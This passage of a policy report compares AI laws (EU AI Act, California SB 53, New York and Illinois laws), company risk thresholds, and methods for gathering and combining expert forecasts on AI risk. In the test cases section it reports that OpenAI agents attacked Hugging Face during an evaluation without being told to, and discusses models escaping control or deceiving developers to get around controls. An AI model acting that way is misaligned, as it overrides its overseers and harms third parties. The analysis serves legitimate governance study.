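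A trigger based on economic growth comes late. Statistical offices publish growth figures months afterwards, revise them, and cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other causes. If Muehlhauser is right that a transformation can become almost unavoidable decades before anyone can measure it, the rule would take effect when little could still be changed. Legislators can partly avoid this delay by covering harm that a developer could foresee. The rule then applies in time, but it depends on a forecast that the developer usually makes.

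### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* gives the definition alongside the article. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models and able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

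Harm to "society as a whole" is broad enough to include a transformation. The Act's underlying test is capability, with compute used as a convenient proxy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities, but the European Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي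 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, and that in October it was reviewing their replies. The requests do not imply that any company broke the law.

The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. It turns the broad definition into four risks that every signatory must assess:

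- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

These are severe forms of misuse and misalignment. Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include threats to economic security, threats to democratic processes, and concentration of power. A company could therefore decide that its model endangers the balance of power in society and treat that as a systemic risk, or it could consider the matter and leave it off the list. The European regime comes closer than any of the American laws to covering transformation, but only through this open-ended search, which the company itself carries out.

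Signatories to the code define tiers of risk, and they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution and may take surveys and combined forecasts into account. Expert probabilities thus already play a small part in how companies comply with European law.

The compute threshold is becoming outdated, much as the export limits did. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, and warned that hundreds of models might pass $10^{25}$ within a few years. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and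 a procedure for companies to contest the presumption. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

A threshold that is too low still covers the most powerful models, but regulators must then spread their attention over many others. The drafters already thought the Commission had too few technical staff and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

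### The three American state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) repeat California's almost word for word. So do those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed bill, which is an earlier text than the one the governor signed.

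| Law | Models covered | Company size for the fullest duties | Harm in question | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over $10^{25}$ operations (presumption), or designation by the Commission | No revenue threshold | "Systemic risk" | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Enacted September 2025 |
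| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | From January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

In the American laws, a "catastrophic risk" must come from a single incident, and the AI model must contribute to it in one of three ways. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can escape the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude harm from information already publicly available in much the same form, and the lawful activity of the federal government.

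Compute triggers a developer's duties, and the fullest set also depends on revenue. The figures for deaths and damage, 50 people and a billion dollars, only describe how large a harm the developer must try to foresee.

The laws mainly require openness. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report "critical safety incidents". California also requires it to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. New York adds an oversight office, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement.

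None of these laws lets a state decide that a model is too dangerous to release. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, where companies must disclose their risks and investors judge them. Disclosure works only if someone checks it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois goes further and requires yearly independent audits from 2028, which Latham & Watkins identifies in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* as the law's biggest departure from the other two. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could comply fully and still be dangerous.

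The three laws may have influence outside the states that passed them. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois, so companies may find it simplest to follow the same rules everywhere.

Even so, the laws are about very severe misuse and malfunction, and California's legislature described its concern in nearly those words. Because they require a single incident, the laws exclude most of what would make AI transformative. A steady fall in workers' share of income would not qualify, however large it became. If an AI system escaped control and killed people during a transformation, the laws would apply, but they would apply in the same way if the rest of the economy had hardly changed.

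### Company thresholds

The American laws let companies define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a large developer to describe in detail how it defines them, and California has a similar requirement. A threshold that began as a voluntary promise can therefore become part of a plan that the company is legally required to follow.

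The table compares two kinds of threshold, one for help with weapons and one for AI that speeds up AI research. The thresholds come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in mid-2025.

| Company and level | Help with weapons | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
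| OpenAI, "Critical" | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of one without people | Fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | Fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
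| Anthropic, higher | Substantially improves the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Brings about two years of typical progress in one year |

Anthropic put a number on its higher research threshold. It used *effective compute*, a measure that combines the growth in computing power with improvements in method, and estimated that the leading models' effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of such growth in a single year would be

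$$35 \times 35 = 1225,$$

which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold.

The weapons thresholds describe misuse. They measure how much more a malicious person could do with the model than without it, so companies respond by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and protecting the weights from theft. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had passed the lower weapons threshold. Most capability triggers will probably work this way in practice, with companies adding safeguards before they know whether a model is dangerous.

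A research threshold measures whether AI has begun to drive technological progress, starting with progress in AI itself. AI can cross it without a malicious user, a malfunction or a victim. The research threshold is therefore the closest thing to a trigger for transformation in any of these documents. It resembles the first of Karnofsky's descriptions, in which AI does the work of scientists, and it could provide warning before the change appeared in economic statistics.

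But the warning would go to a company, which would respond mainly with tighter security and more evidence that its models were under control. Those steps reduce the danger of theft and misalignment but don't address taxes, wages or the company's own power. Neither threshold requires the company to tell a finance ministry that the ministry's forecasts may be out of date.

AI's contribution to faster research is also hard to measure. Research may speed up because a company has bought more chips or hired better people, and only its own staff can separate these causes. The European code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk rather than as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. In California, faster research would matter only if it contributed to a weapon, a crime committed by AI without human supervision, or a loss of control.

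A company can also change its own policy. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the state could not forbid the change.

### A trigger based on profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, proposed a trigger based on effects. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became far larger than any normal business could earn. The paper suggested that companies might agree because the promise costs little while such profits remain unlikely and brings them goodwill in the meantime.

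They measured profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their illustrative version the company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1 per cent of world product. It gives 1 per cent of the profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world product, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If $\pi$ is the company's profit and $Y$ is gross world product, the donation is

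$$
W(\pi) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \pi \le 0.001Y \\
0.01(\pi - 0.001Y) & 0.001Y < \pi \le 0.01Y \\
0.00009Y + 0.2(\pi - 0.01Y) & 0.01Y < \pi \le 0.1Y \\
0.01809Y + 0.5(\pi - 0.1Y) & \pi > 0.1Y
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion. It gives nothing from the first $100 billion, $9 billion from the next $900 billion and $200 billion from the last trillion, or $209 billion in all. The thresholds are set as shares of world product, so they would grow tenfold if the economy did.

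This trigger has two advantages over the legal ones. It does not require wrongdoing or an accident, and it does not require agreement on what counts as transformative AI, because the contract uses only financial accounts and a figure for world output.

But the lowest step is not a reliable sign of transformation. Saudi Aramco earned about $161 billion, more than 0.1 per cent of gross world product, by selling oil in 2022. The higher steps are more convincing, but a company could change enormously without reaching them. It might spend its income on more data centres, move profits to an affiliate, or use its best systems for its own research and report little profit. If competition kept prices low, the gains would go to customers and other businesses. The clause also binds only companies that sign it. Because it is a plan for sharing a windfall, it would not slow a dangerous project or limit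 what a company could do with the money it kept.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The American federal government has so far preferred agreements to statutes. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

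Despite the accord's name, its reported measures concern how companies supervise themselves. An auditor and a board committee may catch carelessness, and would have been useful before the summer's incidents. They are much less suited to a well-run company whose success is the problem, because a board's usual job is to look after the company.

By November Trump had also signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He had chosen a voluntary partnership, rather than an industry-wide requirement, for American intelligence agencies to screen frontier models before release. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the three state laws remain law, but their future depends partly on the courts and Congress. The European rules are more settled. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed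 the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment software. The duties for general-purpose models already applied, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers in August as planned, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Four test cases

The case with the most rules is a man asking an AI system to help him make a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Criminal law already applies to him, and the police can arrest him before he hurts anyone. The special rules add duties for the developer. Help with such weapons is one of the three routes to catastrophe in the American laws and one of the four specified risks in the European code, and companies have devoted much of their testing to it.

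The American laws don't cover models trained with less compute than the threshold, though California's legislature accepted that such models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need a new law. The exclusion for public information is also open to dispute, because a model may connect publicly available facts with an explanation that isn't available elsewhere. But legislators could close these gaps in the rules against misuse without any theory of transformative AI.

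In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. SB 53 describes this kind of conduct almost exactly, as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the attack would count as a catastrophe only if it did damage on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. Under the law, a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, which an attack on a website is unlikely to do.

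A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out is exempt. The attack began during an evaluation, so whether this duty applied would depend on what the evaluation was for and whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Oddly, the law might not require anyone to report the clearest warning so far of the kind of catastrophe it covers.

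New York's and Illinois's laws were also not yet in force in July, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. Under the EU AI Act, the event would fit two of the specified risks, loss of control and cyber offence. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the law did not cover an attack by an unreleased model, although companies that signed the code have promised to manage risks during development too. Hugging Face could still sue under ordinary law. Rules for this case exist, but they depend too much on whether anyone is hurt and whether the model has been released. A duty to report serious loss of control, whether or not it hurts anyone, would close much of this gap. It would improve the rules on accidents and misalignment rather than create a separate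 rule for transformative AI.

**Lawful dominance.** One company's AI could become so much better than its rivals' that governments could not defend their networks, run their hospitals or plan their budgets without it. The company could reach this position without bribing anyone or breaking a contract. American competition law forbids firms from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly shutting out rivals, but generally allows a monopoly that comes from a better product. None of the three state laws would apply, because there would be no single incident and no weapon, crime or escape from control. In Europe, the company might list concentration of power among its model's systemic risks, but it would be making that assessment itself.

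If a state gains the power instead, AI laws cover even less. The American laws exclude the lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constitutions, courts and elections remain as checks, and they may be enough. But they work partly because rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI might replace all of them.

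In a Council on Foreign Relations survey published in July 2026 (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*), 75 per cent of foreign policy experts expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035, and almost 70 per cent expected AI companies to be the most powerful of those actors. Only 5 per cent thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up with AI. These are political expectations from people who mostly do not build AI, so they show concern rather than a measured loss of power. More than 70 per cent also thought that a serious accident was the most likely trigger for better governance, but a lawful rise to power might never cause such an accident.

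**Mass job loss.** In the last case, AI takes over most office work within a few years, every employer gives proper notice, and unemployment reaches 25 per cent. The special AI laws again do not apply, because lost wages spread over thousands of employers are not property damage from a single incident. From December 2027 the EU AI Act will regulate software that selects or manages workers as "high-risk", but those rules cover how the software treats people, not how many people an employer needs. The European code mentions economic security among its examples, but with the same weakness as before. A Windfall Clause would pay out only if a signatory made enough of the profit.

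Ordinary law does have an effects trigger for job losses. The United States automatically extends unemployment benefits in any state where insured unemployment, the share of covered workers who are claiming benefits, reaches 5 per cent and is at least a fifth higher than its average in the same period of the previous two years. The trigger applies whatever caused the rise, so officials would not have to prove that AI was responsible. But the extension lasts only weeks or months, because Congress designed it for recessions, in which most people eventually find work again. Because of the comparison with earlier years, it can also end when unemployment stays high but stops rising. The money comes largely from taxes on employers' payrolls, which shrink as jobs disappear.

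## How expert probabilities are gathered and combined

The case for special rules depends partly on the probabilities experts assign to transformative AI and its dangers. *Elicitation* is the structured process of getting such judgements from people. Researchers define an event, choose respondents, ask the question, share the respondents' reasons, let them revise their answers, combine the answers, and score them if the outcome becomes known. Choices made at these steps can make the published figure several times higher or lower, even if no expert changes their mind about AI.

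### Defining the event

A good forecasting question lets people who disagree about the future agree later on who was right. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called LEAP. As Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, respondents see in advance exactly how the organisers will judge each outcome. In one question, they forecast the highest score any AI model will have reached on a named mathematics test by a given date. The organisers still had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons because respondents had misread it.

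Making a forecasting question precise can also narrow it to a smaller event than the one people care about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, discusses forecasting websites that ask when AGI will arrive. The sites need concrete tests, which usually set a lower bar than AGI as most people understand it, so their forecasts probably give earlier dates than surveys that use a broader definition.

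Public debate about AI often confuses four events:

- **A capability.** Someone has built a system that meets a stated standard, such as HLMI. It may exist only inside the company that made it.
- **A transformative effect.** AI has changed the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.
- **A catastrophe of a stated size.** AI has caused at least a certain number of deaths or a certain amount of damage.
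- **Extinction or disempowerment.** Humanity has died out, or has permanently and severely lost control of its future.

Computer scientists usually forecast AI's capabilities, while economists usually forecast its effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked separately how probable each was and how it would affect the American economy. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists still expected growth of only about 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, a rate at which an economy doubles in 20 years. But the same paper cites researchers who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly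 50 per cent if AI can broadly replace human labour. Both forecasts assume very capable AI, so better evidence about when it will arrive would not show which is right. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what such AI would do, not about how fast it would improve.

A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without a numerical threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe and that experts may have had different harms in mind.

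The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The tournament's *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions about world events, gave medians of 9 per cent for catastrophe and 1 per cent for extinction. Reporting the superforecasters' catastrophe figure as a figure for extinction would overstate their estimate of extinction risk ninefold.

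Forecasters can also disagree less when they are asked about a different event. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together sceptics and people worried about AI. The two groups' forecasts were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe, meaning roughly extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The organisers also asked how likely AI was, within the next thousand years, to cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. For this broader event, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent.

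### A chain of conditional probabilities

Suppose that $C$ means the capability arrives by 2100, $T$ that it transforms the world, $K$ that a catastrophe of a stated size follows, and $X$ that the catastrophe ends in extinction or disempowerment. The probability that all four happen is

$$P(C,T,K,X) = P(C)\,P(T\mid C)\,P(K\mid C,T)\,P(X\mid C,T,K)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an expert puts the four factors at 80, 50, 20 and 25 per cent. Multiplying them in turn gives an 80 per cent chance of the capability, 40 per cent of the capability and a transformation, 8 per cent of those two and a catastrophe, and 2 per cent of the whole sequence. A journalist could quote any of these four results as the expert's estimate of "the risk from AI", and the highest is 40 times the lowest.

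Someone else might agree with her about the 80 per cent but think transformation very unlikely, or expect it to go well. A survey about capabilities could not distinguish these people. It can supply the first factor in an argument about catastrophe, but someone still has to estimate the others.

The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. Terrorists might cause a catastrophe with AI that never transforms the economy, and people might lose control of their future without mass deaths. To estimate the total probability of extinction or disempowerment, the expert would have to include the other routes. People who multiply a long chain of factors and leave out those routes will get a figure that is too low.

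Risk analysts use similar chains for misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses one that multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. The paper's own method is more detailed. For cyberattacks, experts estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and the damage from a success. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected damage is then $20 million a year. If AI doubled the success rate, it would add another $20 million a year.

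Experts may find these smaller questions easier, and a reader can see which estimate matters most. But Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. The method therefore suits misuse better than many of the changes that would make AI transformative.

### Choosing people and asking them

Most earlier surveys of AI experts recruited researchers who had published at leading research conferences. They know the technology, but not necessarily how businesses adopt it or how governments respond. The LEAP organisers invited computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, and added superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

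Most people on such lists never answer. LEAP's full list of 719 computer scientists yielded 61 participants. LEAP's respondents also differed from the experts it set out to represent. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, made up 14 per cent of the target group but 28 per cent of respondents. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18 per cent of the target group but 8 per cent of respondents.

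The organisers corrected for this by *weighting* the answers. If a group is twice as common among respondents as it should be, each member's answer counts about half as much. Murphy and colleagues found that this barely changed the main results. But weighting can correct only for traits that researchers have recorded. If people who expect dramatic change are more willing to answer than colleagues of the same age, job and affiliation, weighting will not remove the bias.

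A single number doesn't show how unsure an expert is, so LEAP's organisers often ask for three: a median, a value that the outcome has a 25 per cent chance of falling below, and one that it has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. Hemming sets out the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. Under this protocol, an expert instead gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between the two extremes. She might answer 5, 40 and 15 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. Supporters say that letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces errors in judging how sure they are.

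All this detail takes effort. For one model of ransomware attacks on small firms, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) required each expert to supply 50 sets of estimates with reasons. Researchers who ask fewer questions must fill the gaps themselves, as the analysts of the AI Impacts surveys do when they fit a curve through each person's few answers, a problem that Adamczewski (2024) takes up in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

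### Feedback, revision and rewards

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Someone who misread a question or overlooked an argument can find out and correct the mistake, which a one-off survey doesn't allow. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons show when two people have answered different questions. Saeri and colleagues put 272 people through three such rounds.

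If experts' answers move closer together, the experts may have learned something or simply drifted towards the group's average. Their reasons for revising can help to show which. Some disagreements barely change. In the 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They had an incentive to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

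| Method | Who answers | Feedback | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Usually authors of AI research | None | Usually none, though some pay a flat fee |
| Delphi study | Invited specialists | The group's answers and reasons between rounds | Usually none |
| Standing panel, such as LEAP | Invited experts, superforecasters and the public | Group results, and personal accuracy as outcomes become known | A fee for each survey, plus prizes for accuracy |
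| Tournament, such as the one in 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | Months of discussion | Rewards for accurate forecasts and useful reasons |
| Open platform, such as Metaculus or Manifold | Anyone who joins | The current group forecast at any time | Points, reputation or winnings |

A standing panel also surveys the same people repeatedly, so if its median changes, researchers can check whether individuals changed their minds or different people responded. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, which is a serious effort for an opinion poll but not much time for five or six questions about the future of a technology.

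Open platforms react fastest, and Sarma and colleagues say they have a good record on well-specified, short-term questions. They are less suited to distant ones. Someone who bets on an event in 2060 cannot use the money in the meantime. When few people trade, a rich participant with a stake in an AI company could move the price to improve the company's public image. Members also see the group's forecast before they make their own, so a thousand forecasts may reflect far fewer than a thousand independent judgments.

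*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes replacing human panels with language models that play the experts and the mediator, with a different persona for each expert. Researchers could easily rerun such a panel and change one piece of evidence at a time, which is hardly possible with busy specialists. But personas built on one model share its training and probably many of its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who learned different things.

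### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The mean is 17.2 per cent and the median is 5 per cent.

Some forecasters prefer the *geometric mean of odds*. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a probability $p$ becomes $p/(1-p)$. The five answers become odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives

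$$O = (0.001 \times 0.0101 \times 0.0526 \times 0.25 \times 1.5)^{1/5} \approx 0.046$$

Converting back, $O/(1+O)$ is about 4.4 per cent. The same method is also known as averaging the log odds.

The three summaries respond differently when one expert changes her answer:

| Summary | Original answers | Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest rises from 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.2% |
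| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

The **mean** makes sense if one expert is right, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which expert is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on these grounds. If each of the five is equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 60 per cent, and someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should take that chance seriously. Expected losses also rise in proportion to probability, so the difference between 1 and 3 per cent matters much more to a government than the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

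But when the true probability is tiny, one badly mistaken person can dominate the mean. A commenter on that essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Another reader replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. The numbers can be identical in both cases, so no formula can distinguish them without information about why people answered as they did.

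The **geometric mean of odds** gives more influence to answers near zero or 100 per cent. It assumes that someone who answers one in a million has strong evidence for being so sure. That may be true of an engineer who has studied thousands of similar parts, but in a survey about AI a person may type a tiny number just to mean "no". If one respondent enters exactly zero, the combined figure is zero whatever the others answer.

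The method can also produce probabilities that do not add up to 100 per cent when they should. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 per cent to a different event and 25 per cent to each of the others. The method gives each event 32.5 per cent, which adds up to 97.5 per cent, while the mean gives each a third. An analyst can rescale the results, but then the figure for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

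Its supporters rely mostly on its record. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends it as the default partly because it did better than the mean and the median in the two large tests the author knew of. This is good evidence for similar questions, but researchers could test the methods only on questions whose answers were known, which excludes the long-range and unprecedented events at issue here.

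The **median** ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which protects it from careless or strategic ones. Murphy and colleagues note that it performs well across many kinds of question. It is misleading when a group has split into camps. If five people answered 1, 1, 2, 50 and 60 per cent, the median would be 2 per cent, but replacing one of the sceptics with someone who says 60 would raise it to 50. When respondents divide their probability among several scenarios, the medians need not add up to 100 per cent, so LEAP's organisers report means instead.

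All three methods give a figure between the lowest and highest answers, but the right figure can lie outside that range. Suppose two experts start at 50 per cent, and each separately finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25 per cent, which cuts the odds to a third. If the evidence is independent, someone who has both pieces should cut the odds to a ninth and arrive at 10 per cent, below either expert. If both experts relied on the same paper, the combined estimate should stay at 25 per cent. AI specialists share much of their evidence, so the information in a survey grows more slowly than the number of specialists surveyed.

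A report that gave only "5 per cent" or "17 per cent" for the five experts would leave out the most important fact, that the highest answer is 600 times the lowest. A reader who has all the answers can choose a summary that suits the decision and ask the expert who said 60 per cent why she differs from the one who said 0.1 per cent.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

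$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a parliament will pass a bill this year and a 30 per cent chance that a company will release a new model. Both happen. Her scores are $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$, which average 0.265. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 per cent both times would have scored 0.25, slightly better than she did.

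The score rewards honesty. If she truly believes that an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$, she expects a score of

$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when $p = q$, so she can't improve her expected score by overstating or understating her confidence. LEAP's organisers use rules with this property to award their accuracy prizes.

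Researchers can test an elicitation method by asking people to estimate future events and then comparing the estimates with what happened. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes such a test, in which 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

For a forecast about 2100, $o$ does not yet have a value, and if the event is extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Even when the outcome is known, one outcome is weak evidence about whether a small probability was right. If the five experts' catastrophe has not happened by the end of the century, the expert who said 1 per cent will score 0.0001 and the one who said 5 per cent will score 0.0025. Both scores are good, and both experts would have expected this outcome. Researchers would need the outcomes of many similar questions to judge which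 expert's probability was more accurate, and this forecast provides only one.

For some questions, LEAP's organisers ask panellists to predict each other's answers, which gives a result sooner but tests knowledge of opinion. The main alternative is to score the same people on questions that resolve within a few years and give more weight to those who do well. Murphy and colleagues plan to examine whether accuracy on near-term questions correlates with particular long-run beliefs. A correlation would show what good short-range forecasters believe about 2100, but not whether skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores carries over to an unprecedented event.

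## What surveys of AI researchers have found

People have polled AI researchers about the future of their field for about half a century. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a conference in 2006 for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of those who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years.

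### A poll in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, review those earlier polls and report their own. They contacted 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They used the older definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet because it covers most human professions rather than every task. The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. These dates are slightly too early because the calculation left out anyone who answered "never". About 4 per cent answered "never" for the 50 per cent date and 16.5 per cent for the 90 per cent date.

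The respondents then assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 52 per cent to good outcomes and 31 per cent to bad ones, including 18 per cent for an existential catastrophe. The four groups differed a good deal:

| Group | Invited | Replied | 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
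| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
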